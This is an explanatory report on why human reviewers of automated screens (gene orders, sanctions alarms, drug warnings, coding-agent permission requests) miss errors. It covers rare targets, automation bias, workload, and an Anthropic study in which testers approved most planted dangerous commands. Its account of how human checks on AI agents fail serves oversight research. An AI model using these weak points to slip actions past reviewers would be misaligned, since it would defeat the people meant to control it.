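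People probably don't adjust this far. The model matches the 7% miss rate of Wolfe's volunteers at 50% prevalence, but at 1% prevalence it predicts a miss rate of 51%, while theirs was 30%. The reviewer in the table is also wrong to treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the best criterion in the last row goes back to 1.5, and the reviewer would confirm 93% of the real alarms and about 670 of the 10,000 false ones.

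The largest analysis of these experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports the idea that the criterion shifts. When targets were rare, observers' criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change significantly (0.13). The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

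A higher criterion may not fully explain the mammogram study's results, however. If the radiologists had only raised their criterion, their misses should have risen from 12% to about 17% as their false alarms fell from 27% to 20%. Instead, misses rose to 30%. With only 50 cancers, some of the difference could be due to chance. The rest could come from working in a clinic or from searching less thoroughly.

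The other part of the standard explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, so they may never see the target. A reviewer at a bank might similarly check a customer's date of birth, find nothing wrong, and clear the alarm without opening the ownership records.

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people sorting ambiguous items into categories can shift the other way and call more of them targets, although this hasn't happened reliably in search tasks. Reviewers can call a university to confirm that a customer is genuine, but nobody tells them when a dangerous order gets through. This one-sided feedback may strengthen the prevalence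 effect, though the experiments didn't test it.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more signals from German submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test (1948), people watched a pointer that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports that detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In various later experiments, at least half of the decline usually came in the first 15 minutes.

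Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that in early studies Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect one. A third possibility is that people sometimes look away or daydream, and then report neither real signals nor false ones. This is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. The best remedy depends on the cause, because a break might help someone whose mind has wandered but do little for someone who has learned that signals are rare.

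The vigilance decrement probably matters less to a reviewer with a queue of alarms than to someone watching a live feed. The signals in Mackworth's test were brief, so people could miss one in a moment's inattention, but a flagged order stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. The prevalence effect, however, appears even when people can look for as long as they like.

In some experiments with complex displays, people's performance declined little or not at all over several hours, but they still missed many signals. A manager who compares the first and last hours of a shift could therefore find no difference and overlook a high miss rate in both.

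### Wrong advice

Automation bias doesn't depend on rarity or fatigue. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion. The categories came from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last two columns show each group's overall accuracy, calculated for a system that is wrong 30% of the time, as in those 40, or 1% of the time.

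| Radiologists' experience | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Overall, AI wrong 30% of the time | Overall, AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 79.1% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 80.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 81.9% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the rating right when the machine was wrong. But if the machine were wrong only 1% of the time, this advantage would raise their overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people catch a machine's rare errors, just as it is a poor measure of whether a machine catches rare dangers. The calculation assumes that people would check a more reliable machine just as carefully, but they might well check it less.

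Radiologists who chose the category next to the right one also counted as wrong, so these figures are not miss rates for cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying them directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and gave wrong advice unusually often. Comparing right advice with wrong advice also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. For the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Three readers per group are too few to show that experts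 are immune, and very experienced radiologists did follow wrong advice in the mammogram experiment.

Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not help them much in catching its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed a system's wrong advice even after such a warning.

Automation bias and the prevalence effect can push a person who reviews alarms in opposite directions. Automation bias leads reviewers to confirm false alarms because they trust the system too much, while the prevalence effect means they tend to dismiss an alarm after seeing many false ones. But if a second AI system examines a real alarm and wrongly recommends clearing it, both effects push the reviewer towards dismissing it.

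### Checking language models

Trials with language models have produced mixed results, and most participants were doctors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomized study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading language model gave wrong answers. People might trust fluent, confident text more than a number or a mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

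*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes the largest effect, from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than those working without help. The factor of ten is presumably a ratio of odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. If so, someone who was right half the time without help would be right 91% of the time with correct advice.

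Good advice from a machine doesn't always help much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial, with tasks that revealed information in stages, found a modest improvement. Besides being misled by a bad machine, people can lose the benefit of a good one by ignoring it.

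The main contrary result comes from a randomized trial in real care rather than a simulation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. An attempt to tell apart the notes of doctors with and without its help succeeded little better than chance. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence on whether the doctors would have caught a serious error, because the chatbot's mistakes could be too few to change the overall pattern of the notes.

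### What has helped

Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembles the target eliminated the effect, but it also produced something like a false alarm on every image without a target. The effect came back when researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was a target.

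Giving people more targets to find has worked better. Newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. The fourth set contained many more threats than the others. Their detection improved in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

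Becker and colleagues tested two ways of showing searchers extra targets, using 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In the control condition, 10% of 250 images contained a T. The other conditions added 50 images with feedback, either in one burst with a T in half of them or scattered throughout with a T in every one. Both methods raised detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Bursts in earlier studies had increased false alarms as well as detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

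The added targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the added images. Airports already project fake threats into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. A DNA supplier that planted orders for familiar toxins might make its reviewers better at spotting those toxins but not a new one.

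Planting enough cases would also take work. For one alarm in ten to be a real or planted case, the supplier in the million-order example would have to add about 1,100 planted orders to its 10,010 alarms. Adding a second automated screen might change what reviewers expect with less work, but only 4.5% of alarms were real in that example even when the two screens' errors were independent. The prevalence effect would probably remain at that rate, since most of the experiments that found it used rates of 2% to 5%.

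Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer preserves an independent opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents judged mammograms on their own and then reconsidered after seeing the AI output. Some changed their rating because the output showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Judging first therefore doesn't prevent automation bias, but it lets an employer see when a reviewer has switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

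A second reader may help, although the evidence on the prevalence effect (people miss more targets when targets are rare) is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

The most encouraging results come from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. In trials, AI-supported reading has done at least as well as two readers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: replacing one reader, sorting mammograms by risk, and advising a radiologist. Sorting may change how radiologists judge, because they then read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual.

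These trials are consistent with the experiments on wrong advice. They measure how well a radiologist and a machine perform together, mostly on cases where the machine is right, so the pair can outperform two radiologists even if the radiologist rarely corrects the machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, accepts that AI can match human readers in breast screening but questions the assumption that AI and human readers will catch each other's errors.

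### From radiologists and students to compliance staff

None of these experiments tested people who review gene orders, sanctions alarms or flagged chatbot accounts. Of the three effects, the prevalence effect seems the most likely to apply to them. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who included airport security officers. Real cases were much more common in the experiments than the one real alarm in 1,000 that a DNA supplier's reviewers might see, and larger drops in prevalence produced larger shifts.

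The experimental tasks also differ from a bank reviewer's work. Students looking for a letter press a key every few seconds, and some of their misses are hasty key presses. A bank's reviewer may have several minutes, can look up records and may have to write down a reason, which should prevent such slips. But the Bank of Scotland reviewer's mistake about lifted sanctions was one of interpretation, which a visual search experiment wouldn't capture. Comparing faces in photographs is closer to checking a customer's identity. Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which the prevalence effect appeared in face comparison only when people received feedback.

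Automation bias probably varies across a reviewer's tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can easily check whether an e-mail domain belongs to a university, but not whether a customer's stated purpose is sincere. The reviewer is therefore more likely to accept wrong advice about the purpose.

An employer can test whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by planting cases in which its recommendation is wrong and counting how often reviewers overrule it. A small test would reveal a failure rate as high as those in the mammogram experiment. If reviewers followed 15 of 30 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 31% to 69%. That range is wide, but even its low end would mean that reviewers were letting through a large share of the AI's errors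 of that kind.

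## What happens to human sign-off in working institutions?

Outside experiments, reviewers have queues to clear and targets to meet. Under that pressure, they can end up rubber-stamping, giving nearly every case the same answer without checking enough to know whether it is right. Doctors dismiss about four in five warnings about drug interactions, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. But many of those warnings are unnecessary and most of the requests are probably harmless, so we can't tell from these percentages how many decisions were careless. Better evidence comes from planted cases and investigators' reviews of old decisions.

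### How the habit forms

In the million-order example, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so a reviewer who clears every alarm without reading it is right 99.9% of the time. A new reviewer may check every alarm carefully, but after several hundred harmless orders in a row, most of that checking will seem unnecessary. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that doctors can get so used to dismissing false alerts that they overlook the true ones.

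Managers also decide how many cases a reviewer should close in a day. One reason human oversight of algorithms doesn't always work is that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule", according to Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. To clear a sanctions alarm, a reviewer may only have to pick a reason from a menu, but to stop the payment they may have to collect documents, write a report and explain the delay to the customer. Suppose clearing an alarm takes four minutes, stopping a payment takes an hour, and the reviewer must close 100 alarms in an eight-hour day. The reviewer has time to stop one payment, but stopping a second would put them about half an hour behind.

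The reviewer also hears about only one kind of mistake. A customer whose payment was wrongly stopped will complain, often the same day. When a reviewer dismisses a true alarm, usually nothing happens, so the reviewer has no reason to think the check was too quick.

### 10,000 alarms a day

Suppose a company screens a million such orders every day, and its reviewers must check 10,000 alarms, ten of them real. The time they have for each alarm depends on the size of the team.

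| Reviewers | Alarms each per day | Time per alarm | How often each reviewer meets a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 29 seconds | Every day |
| 32 | 313 | 92 seconds | Every 3 working days |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 minutes | Every 10 working days |
| 625 | 16 | 30 minutes | Every 3 months |

The row with 100 alarms each resembles a real workload. Analysts at CommunityBank of Texas reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day (presumably each), according to Compliance Services Group. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, penalised the bank in 2021. Some banks also have few investigators for their size. The US Department of Justice found that U.S. Bank employed only 32 anti-money-laundering investigators when it had more than $340 billion in assets.

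Hiring more reviewers gives each one more time per alarm but doesn't raise the share of real alarms in the queue. A second automated screen would help with both problems, though it would miss some real alarms. At best, the second screen in the earlier cascade example would leave about 209 alarms, few enough for 13 reviewers to spend half an hour on each.

### Clearing true alarms and approving bad advice

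The mistakes tired reviewers make depend on the kind of output they review. When alarms are mostly false, as with drug warnings and sanctions alarms, the easy response is to dismiss them, and the typical mistake is to dismiss a true one. Other systems propose actions or recommend decisions, such as coding agents and the scores officials use to sort applicants. Because their output is usually acceptable, reviewers find it easy to approve and typically err by approving something harmful.

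A bank reviewer who has stopped paying attention will clear almost every alarm, which means disagreeing with the machine that raised it. An inattentive reviewer supervising a coding agent will instead agree with the machine almost every time. If the bank has an AI model recommend which alarms to clear, the habit of clearing alarms and the habit of agreeing with the machine will both lead the reviewer to follow its recommendations.

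### Doctors and drug warnings

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be unsafe given a patient's allergies, kidney function or other drugs, and doctors can accept or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined results for drug-interaction warnings alone and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of them.

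Many of these overrides were sensible. When pharmacists and doctors later checked overrides against patients' records and medical guidelines, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Common reasons for overriding were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that the doctor would monitor them.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already tried to remove unimportant warnings, but prescribers still overrode 60% of the 24,849 that remained. Researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Prescribers in general may have done better, since the sample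 came from those who overrode most often.

Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at actual harm, but all five recorded more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides.

### Alarms that banks and payment companies cleared

OFAC's 2015 *Settlement Agreement* with PayPal describes in unusual detail how reviewers repeatedly cleared a true alarm. In January 2009, the US government listed one of PayPal's customers as a weapons proliferator. PayPal's filter did not flag the account for about six months, then flagged it seven times.

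| Alarm | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|
| Mid-2009 | Thought the system only wanted to confirm a name and address, and cleared it |
| Four alarms, September to November 2009 | A different employee cleared each one because colleagues had cleared the earlier ones |
| February 2013 | Restricted the account, obtained a passport with the same date and place of birth as the listed person, and cleared it |
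| April 2013 | Blocked the account |

Once the filter worked, it correctly flagged the customer all seven times, but reviewers made the right decision only once. PayPal processed all 136 of this customer's payments after the second alarm, so a correct decision on either of the first two alarms would have prevented them. The four employees who relied on earlier decisions provided no independent check. The payments totaled $7,092, but PayPal agreed to pay $7.66 million to settle these and 350 other apparent violations.

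At State Street, a US bank, the sanctions filter flagged all 45 pension payments to a customer in Tehran, and staff approved every one, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for May 28, 2019* (2019). The alarms went to compliance staff who were not sanctions specialists, so lack of expertise may have mattered more than lack of time. The 45 approvals aren't independent mistakes, because all the payments went to the same person and later reviewers may have followed the first decision.

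CommunityBank of Texas had a similar problem with repeated alarms. After the bank reported a suspicious account to the authorities, staff closed later alarms on it with a note that a new report was not yet due, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021). FinCEN alleged that the bank had failed to file at least 17 reports, the same number that the bank filed late after reviewing its old cases. The 17 may therefore include only the misses that the bank found in its review.

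When alarms arrive faster than staff can review them, a backlog builds up. New York's financial regulator, NYDFS (2025), found serious deficiencies in how Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, monitored transactions. Block's backlog grew from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to BankersOnline, and the company filed some reports over a year after the original alert (Willkie, 2025). Thousands of alerts also went unprocessed at HSBC's US bank, where FinCEN found in 2012 that "staff often cleared alerts without adequate review" (CliftonLarsonAllen, 2018).

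FinCEN (2018) found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could generate. Managers did this to justify hiring fewer investigators, according to Steptoe's *FinCEN Penalizes Compliance Officer for Anti-Money Laundering Failures*. For about five years, the bank's own staff tested activity below the cut-off and found suspicious transactions that the caps had hidden. The caps kept a queue from forming, so a manager who checked only whether investigators kept up with their alerts would have seen no problem.

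### Approving what the machine proposes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often than single commands do.

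Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run.

| | Dangerous commands caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% |
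| Caught by either | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The later rate is close to the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject, so by then the testers may have barely been telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Adding the testers' review to the automated check caught only six more commands. If their misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. A person's approval after an automated check may therefore add even less protection than the testers' 13.6% catch rate suggests.

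Anthropic published these results to promote the automated check. The test was not entirely realistic, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the testers or the automated check in this experiment. It still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when changing important live systems.

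Public officials can be just as reluctant to overrule a score. In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Some may have agreed with the score, but Panoptykon also pointed to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

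### Why a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything approves 100%. Claude Code's 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful users who receive mostly harmless requests. Approvals of the commands Anthropic planted are much stronger evidence of inattention, because users should have rejected every one.

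For drug warnings, the quality of decisions can vary a lot at the same override rate. These figures come from a study by Nanji and colleagues that Poly and colleagues included in their review. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
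| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy warnings and usually wrong to override the kidney warnings. If a hospital tried to reduce overrides of both, it would mostly be pressing doctors to accept unnecessary allergy warnings. It should probably remove many of those and find out why doctors dismiss the kidney warnings.

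### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021) examined such policies for government algorithms and argues that the policies can do harm. They rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. The promise of human review still reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. If the system then harms somebody, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who signed off.

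Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the system.

One reply is that people have information the machine lacks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings for patients with a record of taking such painkillers before, but only 4% of the warnings for other patients. They also overrode 30% of the warnings for patients at greater genetic risk, compared with 39% for the rest. It looks like the doctors were using judgement rather than dismissing warnings indiscriminately,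 although earlier use doesn't guarantee that the drug is safe for the patient.

Another reply is that somebody has to be accountable, and nobody can question or punish software. That is a good reason to name a responsible person, but the reviewer at the end of the queue may be the wrong choice, because reviewers don't usually set their own targets or staffing levels. In the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN penalised a compliance officer rather than the investigators.

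A human reviewer also lets people appeal. A scientist whose order the software wrongly flagged can explain the research to someone who can release the order. But appeals correct only false alarms, because a smuggler whose order the reviewer wrongly cleared will not appeal.

These replies show that people can be useful in the process, which is compatible with Green's proposal. An employer who wants to rely on people to catch the machine's errors should still have to show that those people catch them. For screens against deliberate harm, independent auditors could examine the most sensitive evidence in private, as with detailed error rates.

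### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

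None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and border control | 2 December 2027 |
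| Products under EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Many of the screens in this report may never come under Article 14, because Annex III doesn't specifically list gene-order or sanctions screening.

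Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could teach its reviewers about automation bias and give them an override button, yet still expect each to close 1,000 alarms a day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The provider can improve the screen, but the employer usually decides how much time a reviewer has to look at it.

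### Measuring the reviewers

When airports add fake threats to X-ray images, a practice called threat image projection, the software records whether the screener reports each one and then reveals that it was a test. This gives screeners feedback they don't get when they miss a real weapon.

The company with 10,000 alarms a day could plant ten dangerous cases a day, adding only 0.1% to the workload. If reviewers caught 80% of the 2,500 cases planted over a year of 250 working days, the 95% confidence interval would be about 78% to 82%. But with 100 reviewers, each would see only 25 planted cases, and the interval for someone who caught 20 of them would be 59% to 93%. The company could measure the team well but shouldn't rank individuals on a single year's results. It should also plant some cases that appear to have been cleared before, since such cases misled PayPal's staff.

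In a blind second review, another person judges the same case without seeing the first decision. This would have prevented PayPal's employees from following one another. But like a random audit of passed orders, it finds few misses when real alarms are rare. If the team wrongly clears two real alarms a day, a second reviewer who rechecks 500 cleared alarms a day will come across a miss about once every ten days.

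Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can record it automatically. If a check requires opening three records and a reviewer clears the alarm in five seconds, the reviewer can't have done it properly. A long time is weaker evidence of a proper check, since the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who clears 50 alarms in ten seconds each and spends 45 minutes on each of ten others averages more than seven minutes per alarm.

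Hospitals often measure the share of overrides that later reviewers judge correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues covered, these later reviewers mostly agreed with one another. But this measure leaves out cases in which the first reviewer accepted the machine's output. If 20 of 1,000 AI recommendations are wrong, it misses any of those 20 that the first reviewer accepts.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
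|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 0 of 980 | 40 of 980 |
| Accuracy of overrides | 100% | 29% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 95.6% |

Reviewer A looks better on both percentages but lets through 18 of the machine's 20 mistakes, while Reviewer B lets through four. If those mistakes would release dangerous orders, the employer should prefer Reviewer B, even though 40 harmless orders will have to be checked again.
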